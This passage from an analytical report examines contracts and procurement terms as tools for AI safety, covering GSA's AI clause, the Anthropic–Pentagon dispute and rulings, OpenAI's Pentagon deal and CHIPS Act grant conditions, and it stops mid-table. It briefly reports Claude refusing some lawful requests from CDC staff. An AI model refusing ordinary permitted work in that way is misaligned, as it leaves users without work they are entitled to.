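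Developers would be more willing to accept these terms if customers paid for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to examine when customers would pay. In the model, one developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The chatbot lowers the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice, which bring the firms fines or damage their reputations. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can then add their own safety training before they compete for their own customers.

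Each firm's cost per unit of output is:

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents that safety training can reduce. The firm's own safety training is *k* and the developer's is *n*, both measured in training examples. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, reflects that the developer's general examples suit the firm's work less well than the firm's own examples do. The exponent *β* sets how quickly more training reduces accidents.

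When the developer does more safety training, the firms do less. Suppose the most profitable total for each firm is 50 useful examples, and *ρ* is 0.5. If the developer trains on 900 examples, they are worth 30 to each firm, so each firm adds 20 of its own. If the developer trains on 1,600, they are worth 40, and each firm adds only 10. The total is still 50, so the product is no safer, but the firms have saved money. The developer improves safety only if it trains on more than 2,500 examples.

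The developer can recover some of these savings through higher prices, but it may still invest too little. Suppose an improvement costs it $6 million and saves each of ten firms $1 million. If the developer can charge each firm half of what it saves, it earns $5 million and does not make the improvement, although the firms would together save $10 million. With 20 firms, it would earn $10 million and go ahead. The ten firms could cover the cost by each promising $600,000 in advance, but Tsoy finds that separate price negotiations do not produce this result.

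The model also gives reason to doubt that indemnities improve safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer raises its prices to match, and neither side invests more in safety. An indemnity moves liability in the same way, so in this model it would change only the price. It might do more in practice, because the model assumes both sides can price the risk accurately. A real developer usually knows more about its AI systems than its customers do, and its refusal to cover a risk might reveal doubts about its own safeguards.

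Liability for harm that nobody in the supply chain currently pays for does increase investment in the model, provided that safety training can prevent most of the accidents. This supports safety terms that make the developer pay for harm to outsiders, and weakens the case for terms that only divide the customer's existing losses.

The results come from equations and assumptions rather than data on real contracts, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. In the model, safety training never makes the product less useful, and the developer cannot delay a release. The model is therefore more informative about chatbot errors than about the example term, which may require the developer to give up revenue for months.

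### One customer or many

A single customer usually has little bargaining power. The logistics company's $600,000 a year would be less than 0.001% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The Goodwin partners write that developers negotiate individual contracts only with their largest customers, usually in return for a higher price. A 2012 study of cloud computing contracts by W. Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden also found through interviews that providers were more willing to negotiate with large customers and regulated firms such as banks.

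Customers have more influence when many of them want the same term. In 2023 businesses worried that using generative AI would expose them to copyright lawsuits. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of the year Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM, Adobe, Shutterstock and Anthropic had all offered some protection. Once several vendors had done so, one that refused would have looked riskier.

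A safety clause could spread the same way, although customers, like lenders, have less reason to insist on one that mainly protects other people. The best candidates to ask for one are firms such as banks and hospitals, which buy AI models and are often targets of cyberattacks. A trade association could publish a standard clause and let each member decide whether to ask for it, since a joint refusal to buy without it might breach competition law.

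A duty to send every customer the evaluator's finding before a release would cost the developer less than any other clause. A right to leave without paying the rest of a minimum commitment would put more pressure on it. If 1,000 customers like the logistics company had that right, they could withdraw up to $600 million a year. If 15% of them left, the developer would lose $90 million over a year, as much as a 30-day delay costs it in the running example. But many of these customers would want the new model, and those that had built their products around the developer's service would find it expensive to switch.

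## Governments as buyers: the safety clauses they write

US federal agencies write many of their own contract clauses, and a company that wants their business usually has to accept them. Agencies also have less reason than a bank or a commercial customer to overlook a danger to the public, because protecting the public is part of their job.

### How a purchase imposes a duty

A government normally needs a law to regulate a company. As a buyer, it can write a duty into a contract, and a company that objects can decline to sell. In 1965, for example, President Lyndon Johnson ordered agencies to require their contractors to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote people whom employers had excluded. No statute imposed this duty on private employers in general. Presidents usually base such orders on a 1949 law that lets them set policies for economical and efficient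 purchasing.

Courts do not always accept that basis. They blocked President Biden's 2021 order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, and several ruled that the 1949 law did not authorise it. A safety term for a model that an agency buys would be fairly easy to defend, but a term that stopped the developer from releasing other models to the public would be harder to justify.

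A later president can also withdraw the duty, as President Trump did when he revoked Johnson's order in January 2025. Styles (2025), in *DEI Implementation*, reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole federal government, then told its contracting officers to stop enforcing the related clauses immediately and to remove them from contracts with more than six months left. GSA did this through a class deviation, which changes purchasing rules without waiting for formal rulemaking. The administration used the same method against a 2024 rule on buying sustainable products less than two years after its adoption, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Moves Forward With Rollback Of Sustainable Procurement Language In FAR*. A safety clause that rests only on an executive order could be dropped as easily as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

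### What M-25-22 asks for

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025. The memorandum tells agencies what to put in their AI contracts, so it binds companies only through the terms they sign.

Under the memorandum, agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and must secure the right to move their data to another supplier. They should also require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

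The strictest terms apply to "high-impact" AI, which a companion memorandum defines by how an agency uses a system. The category covers systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit. Agencies must test these systems before use and monitor them afterwards, and the contract has to make both possible. These terms protect people from an agency's own use of AI, but not from criminals who use the same model outside government, for example to attack a hospital.

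### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main purchasing catalogue in August 2025, as FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports. In March 2026, shortly after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, GSA proposed a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001.

GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing to "produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A developer would not have had to retrain its model, but it might have had to switch off safeguards, such as filters that blocked lawful government requests.

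GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the work described in the contract and the features the vendor already sold commercially. But the June draft still took precedence over a vendor's own policies (text quoted in Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). The coalition, which represents contractors, objected that its members could not make AI developers change their standard terms.

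GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, and it took effect on 19 October. It still overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts with a click, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer's safety policy is less likely to conflict with the clause now that the ban on refusals is gone. The override would still matter if, for example, a developer's terms prohibited the tests that the clause allows.

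| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| Vendor's conflicting terms | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |
| Accuracy and neutrality | Commercial efforts to ensure "unbiased AI" | A duty to ensure it | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
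| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI service provider | Separate duties for four types of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

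### What the final clause protects

The most detailed duties concern government data. Contractors must keep it separate from other customers' data, store it only in agreed places and delete it when the contract ends. They can't train models on it unless the contract expressly allows this. MeriTalk reports that if a security incident may affect the data, contractors must disclose it within 72 hours of discovering it and send daily updates until they resolve it.

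This duty would not cover many dangerous events. For example, when Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, the clause would have required a report only if government data was at risk. The contractor must separately report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, but the 72 hours start only when it has actual knowledge of the violation, so a contractor that never checks may have nothing to report.

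A contractor must also give two notices about the model itself. It must normally give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It also has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An agency could therefore learn that a model had become more dangerous, but the developer in the running example could still release its new model to the public on the day it notified the agency, or earlier.

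The clause also requires "commercially reasonable means" for the government to oversee the system, intervene in its work and trace what it did. If a model searches files or carries out a task in several steps, officials must be able to see a summary of the steps it records, but they have no right to an explanation of its internal reasoning. The summary could help an official find out why an AI agent rejected someone's application, so it may protect people who deal with the agency.

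Government testing could protect more people. The clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. "Safety" is broad enough to cover testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks. But the clause doesn't require the government to run any tests, much as Wal-Mart's right to inspect its suppliers' factories didn't require it to inspect them. The March draft provided for testing the system as configured for government users, which would miss a model that the developer had released elsewhere or was still using only internally.

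If a test went badly, the agency could suspend its use of the model immediately and without going to court, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else. The developer might also lose little income. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their chatbots for a year for $1. A public suspension could still worry other customers.

The right to suspend could also work against safety. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who fears that officials could justify dropping a vendor by labeling content "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did, but that officials could still use it to pressure a vendor. An agency that wanted a developer to loosen its safeguards could threaten suspension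 without having to show that the developer had broken the contract.

If an agency terminates a $4 million order for cause, the contractor owes at most $1 million towards decommissioning costs, which are what the agency spends on removing the system. Eight hours of delay would cost the developer in the running example the same amount, at $3 million a day. The government can still use its ordinary remedies for breach, but they cover its own losses.

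### The developer may be outside the clause

Many agencies buy AI from companies that build their products on another developer's model. Under the final clause's flow-down requirement, the contractor must impose certain duties on subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, but only to the extent that they handle government data.

If a software company runs a model with published weights on its own machines and sells the service to an agency, the model's developer never sees the agency's data and so has none of these duties. Bruce Andrews, an executive at the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for protecting records, but the developer usually knows the most about a model's dangerous capabilities.

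The contractor must still use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and Legal 500 advises contractors to use their supply agreements to get the information they need. To protect the public, a term would have to cover the model as well as the data. It could require the contractor to buy only models whose developers had promised to wait for the evaluator's confirmation.

Mondaq's *GSA Introduces New Provision And Clause On Supply Chain Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes a second GSA clause, announced in July 2026, that lets the government remove a product or terminate a contract over supply-chain risks that nobody can reasonably reduce. These can include risks to national security, which might cover a model that is dangerous to people outside government. But the clause was written for all kinds of products and does not set a test for AI models.

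### European and Californian terms

The European Commission's community of public buyers published updated model clauses for AI purchases in March 2025. The clauses build on terms that the city of Amsterdam developed for its own algorithms. They are voluntary, and public bodies that use them must add ordinary terms on matters such as payment and liability. A full version covers systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, and a lighter version covers other systems.

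The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep technical records, allow human oversight and help the buyer explain the system's decisions. The buyer can have an auditor check compliance. A city that bought software to detect welfare fraud could enforce these duties without waiting for a regulator. By using the lighter version, it could also impose some of them on a system subject to less strict rules under the Act.

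These clauses protect the public more directly than GSA's do, because they require the supplier to consider harm to people affected by the system. But they cover only the system that a public body buys and its intended use, so a supplier could comply with all of them and separately release a model that had failed a cyber test.

California relies more on disclosure. Under purchasing guidelines introduced in 2024, bidders must say whether they will supply generative AI or use it in ways that materially affect the work. They describe it on a standard form, and the state can reject a bidder that does not submit one. The agency then assesses the risk before it signs the contract. The form gives officials information when they have the most bargaining power, but it does not commit the supplier to a safety standard.

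MeriTalk reports that GSA's final clause requires contractors to disclose whether a model has been modified to meet a foreign government's requirements. A developer that added safeguards to comply with the EU AI Act might have to report them. The clause does not forbid such changes, but it treats them as possible signs of foreign influence, so a European supplier's compliance might count against it with the US government.

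### Whether agencies use their rights

The GSA clause is too new for auditors to have judged how agencies enforce it. The record of older purchasing duties suggests that agencies often fail to check compliance.

Since the end of 2017, US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information have had to meet cybersecurity requirements. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors had not implemented them consistently, despite the risk of suits under the False Claims Act. Some did not enforce strong passwords, and contracting offices had often failed to check compliance. In November 2025 the department began to phase in a programme that will require many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

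A specialised office in the Labor Department enforced the affirmative action duties, but it evaluated only about 2% of contractors' workplaces a year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that about 85% of the workplaces selected for review had not submitted their written plans within the required 30 days.

The duties had some effect despite weak enforcement. The economist Conrad Miller found in a 2017 study that the Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the workplace first became subject to them. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a federal contractor. Miller attributes this partly to improvements in how employers screened applicants. An AI developer that set up a testing process to win government contracts might likewise keep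 it for all its models, since running two processes could cost more than running one.

An agency that depends on a supplier may also be reluctant to punish it. Amanda Girth reported in 2014 that burdensome procedures discouraged American public managers from penalizing contractors for poor performance. GSA's right to suspend avoids much of that procedure, but an agency that has built its daily work around one model would still be reluctant to use that right.

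### Testing agreements with government institutes

The US and UK governments also test models under agreements that are separate from purchasing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models from several developers.

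These agreements probably do not bind the developers to much. The American institute described each of its 2024 agreements as a memorandum of understanding, which parties typically use when they do not want enforceable duties. Some terms, such as those on confidentiality, may still be binding, but the institute did not publish the texts. The British government's published memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, is expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

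Even a binding right of access would not give an institute the power to stop a release. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and they published their findings about four weeks after the release. Anthropic received expert advice but did not need anyone's approval. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians had no contract to enforce, so they used an open letter to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests.

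Unlike most counterparties, the institutes have the expertise to test a model and earn no income from selling it. Purchasing agencies have contracts but little of that expertise. A government could combine the two by buying models only from developers that promise to submit each new model to the institute and wait for its findings before release. If a developer broke this promise, the agencies could stop buying from it, using the institute's report as evidence.

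## When the supplier sets the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Safety terms in contracts usually restrict the developer, but Anthropic's agreements with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, restricted the customer. They barred the military from using Claude for two purposes that Anthropic considered unsafe. The Pentagon wanted these limits removed, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon used powers that no bank or business customer has.

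### Limits that rested on the contract alone

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

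The partners had to accept a usage policy. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. Once a model was running on military systems, the company could not alter it, switch it off or see what users asked it. If the military had broken the limits, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or the press.

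### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the whole department. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put wording similar to "all lawful uses" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

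For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also argued their case in public.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

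The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he made two formal determinations under different statutes. Michael was still negotiating the next morning, when he sent Amodei new wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

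Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's $200 million maximum. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. The revenue estimate assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two determinations. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

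### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials and officers are accountable to voters, Congress and the courts for how the country fights, while a company's executives are not. A supplier that forbids a lawful use replaces public rules with its own. A commander under attack also cannot stop to work out whether a usage policy covers the situation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from an advocacy group that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

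Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to depart from a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions. But even occasional calls such as these would be hard to accept in combat.

The Pentagon also worried that the model might refuse an order or contain restrictions the department did not know about. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

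Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A company can decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, and a customer that disagrees can buy from someone else.

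This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The limit on weapons depended on a technical judgement about Claude, which Anthropic was well placed to make. The limit on surveillance depended partly on the view that the law is inadequate. An AI company has no special authority on that question, though it doesn't need any to turn down a sale.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. But the Pentagon could change its plans, and under a contract term it would have needed Anthropic's consent to do so.

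The military can decide what it will do and the supplier can decide what it will sell, as long as the military can easily replace the supplier. These two principles conflict if it cannot, or if it punishes the supplier for refusing.

### Two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two statutes against it. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to federal agencies more widely. Both let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for banning a contractor. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before Anthropic's case.

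Lin ruled on section 3252 on 27 August 2026. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on section 4713 on 25 September.

| Question | Section 3252, before Lin | Section 4713, before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
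| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Mainly because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated due process | No |

### Lin's ruling

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a system, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and put them in a contract. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on its terms.

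The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could do neither, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. Lin also noted that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update.

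Section 3252 also requires the secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth stated that none was available without discussing any alternative. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, with the help Amodei had offered.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance". Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while receiving high security clearances and good reviews.

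Courts give the government more freedom to manage its contractors than to regulate other companies. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because the measures went far beyond ending a contract. Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute allowed this. MeriTalk reports that Lin also ruled against eight other agencies' final orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

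### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other determination while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion upholding the determination.

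The majority held that section 4713 does not require malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and therefore implied bad intent. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, which favours Anthropic's reading. But Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item on the list and used "any person" where section 3252 has "adversary", which supports the majority.

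Because the Pentagon did not have to prove malice, its burden was much lighter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Mondaq adds that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot interfere with a model after delivery.

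The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the agency's staff, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. The majority in Washington treated the refusals as evidence that Claude might also refuse requests during a military operation, when lives could depend on it.

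Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have held that the Pentagon had used it unlawfully. The majority's reading lets officials apply section 4713 to a supplier that means no harm but whose safeguards interfere with what they want to do.

The difference in wording explains why the courts disagreed about malice, but not why they disagreed about speech. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link. One partial explanation is that Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, which were openly punitive, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

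The courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin held that the government had shown no particular urgency to justify skipping this step. She reasoned that any risk from future models could be addressed later because the Pentagon controls when it installs them. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent because war with Iran began within days. It also held that the failure to follow the statute's notice procedure was harmless because Anthropic responded later and did not change Hegseth's mind.

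### What is still in force

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in mid-November. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. The National Law Review reports that her permanent injunction remains in place and that nothing further has happened in the California case.

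The surviving determination is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. A defence contractor may have to remove Claude from work it does for the Pentagon, but can normally keep using it for unrelated business. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon had not yet posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

The government has continued to work with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company discussed its new Mythos model with White House officials, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded and described the continuing work as limited.

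### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic. It named three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It then published excerpts from the contract.

The excerpts let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban the weapons. The contract thus mostly repeats limits the government has set for itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later change to them would not loosen its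 limits.

After criticism that the surveillance terms were weak, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended them within days. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

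The amendment addressed part of Anthropic's concern, because American law gives agencies considerable freedom to buy such data. But Anthropic had also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a ban on intentional surveillance would not clearly cover.

OpenAI has better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software on them and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. The software could block a forbidden request before anyone had to prove a breach. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater", though OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic was losing.

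OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. That could be slow, because many federal contracts require the supplier to keep working during a dispute, and the published excerpts do not show whether this one does. Termination would also put OpenAI in Anthropic's position in February, withholding something the military wants.

The comparison weakens the Pentagon's claim that it feared interference. Anthropic could not access its models once the military had installed them, whereas OpenAI operates the systems that run its models. If interference were the main concern, OpenAI would pose the greater risk. The more important difference is probably that OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic did not.

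### A safety term against a state

Anthropic's limits had some effect. They stayed in its agreements for two years, and the Pentagon had to ask the company to remove them. No court decided whether the Pentagon would have been liable for breaking them, because the lawsuits were about how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for refusing to remove them.

An ordinary customer that dislikes a term can leave, and the supplier loses that customer's business. The Pentagon could also threaten Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to private defence contractors. Even though courts blocked the broadest measures, other developers now know that refusing a contract term can put far more than the contract at risk, so they may ask for weaker limits or none. In briefs filed in Lin's court, trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures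 would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also creates a problem for enforcement. A use limit protects the public better if the developer can detect and stop a forbidden use, but that ability also makes it easier for officials to argue that the developer could "manipulate" a military system. A neutral evaluator with access to the records could check compliance without being able to switch the system off, though the Pentagon would have to trust the evaluator with classified information.

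The parties could agree in advance that a dispute over use limits would lead only to an orderly change of supplier. This would help, but American courts do not treat a contract as surrendering the government's public powers unless it does so unmistakably. They can still hold the government liable for breaking a contract, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) after Congress withdrew the favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised to companies taking over failing savings banks. Anthropic might recover lost income under a similar promise, but the money would not protect anyone from surveillance or an unreliable weapon.

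The release covenant in the running example is less likely to cause this kind of conflict, because it restricts what the developer may launch rather than what a customer may do. But if the Pentagon wanted a new model for an urgent operation before the evaluator had confirmed the model's safeguards, officials could argue that the developer's contract with a bank was denying the military something it needed, and use section 4713 against the developer. The covenant could include a narrow exception that lets the developer supply the government without releasing the model to everyone else, while the evaluator continues its tests in a classified setting.

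## Grants with conditions: the CHIPS Act awards

A government can also attach conditions to a company's grant, and hold back later instalments or demand repayment if the company breaks them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and the Commerce Department negotiated contracts with the recipients. The largest award went to the chipmaker Intel. Nine months after signing Intel's contract, the department dropped most of the conditions and took a stake of almost 10% in the company.

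### What Congress required and what the contract added

Congress wrote a few conditions into law. Under the U.S. Code (2021), the Commerce Secretary must set dates by which each project has to start and finish. If a project misses them, the secretary must progressively recover the award, up to the full amount.

Two further rules, known as guardrails, mainly concern China. A company must repay its whole award if it knowingly does joint research on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern", which includes companies under Chinese control. Orrick's *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022) explains that the same penalty applies if the company materially expands its chipmaking in China within ten years. There are exceptions for older types of chip. Congress also barred companies from spending award money on dividends or buying back their own shares, and required them to make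 commitments to workers, including disadvantaged ones.

The department added many more conditions by contract. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) provided up to $7.865 billion, which the department would pay in instalments as Intel reached milestones at its plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. If a project outside Oregon generated more cash than an agreed threshold, Intel would share the excess with the government, up to 75% of that project's grant. The published copy blacks out the thresholds and percentages.

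The contract also restricted buybacks more than the statute, which let a company spend the grant on a factory and its own cash on buybacks. Intel promised to make almost no buybacks for two years and only limited ones for the next three. It also agreed to work in good faith on childcare benefits, such as a trial payment of $200 a month to the families of hourly workers.

Some of the remedies would suit a safety covenant. Intel agreed that breaking certain promises, including those about the guardrails and the worker training programmes, would cause irreparable damage, and that the department could seek an injunction without proving a loss. The bank in the running example would want the same clause. But the department could waive most of the conditions in writing, without anyone else's consent. One exception was the completion deadline for each project, which the department could change only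 through a statutory procedure that included notifying Congress.

### Delays in Ohio

Intel's award was smaller than the $8.5 billion the department had proposed in March 2024. The official reason, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Intel and Biden-Harris Administration finalize $7.86 billion funding award*, was that Congress had required the programme to pay for Secure Enclave, a separate $3 billion project to make chips for the military. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and U.S. ink funding contract* instead attributes the cut to changes in Intel's plans, including a delay of several years in Ohio. If that is right, the department had already reduced the award in response to one delay.

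In February 2025 Intel said it would not finish its first Ohio plant until 2030, and in July it slowed construction again. The Ohio Department of Development's *Grant Agreement*, which offered Intel up to $600 million of state money, had set a completion date of 31 December 2028. Under the federal contract, delays in building the plant also delayed the government's payments to Intel, which was short of cash.

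### The exchange of conditions for shares

On 7 August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his business ties to China. The two men met four days later. On 18 August the Commerce Department proposed exchanging the grant for shares, and Intel signed the agreement on 22 August.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government would pay $5.7 billion of the grant early and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave as that work progressed. In return, it would receive up to 433 million shares at an average of about $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Washington had already awarded Intel this money, though Intel had not yet met all the conditions for receiving it.

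The parties rewrote the contract on 27 August. The table shows what happened to the main conditions.

| Condition | Where it came from | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by milestone | Contract | Dropped |
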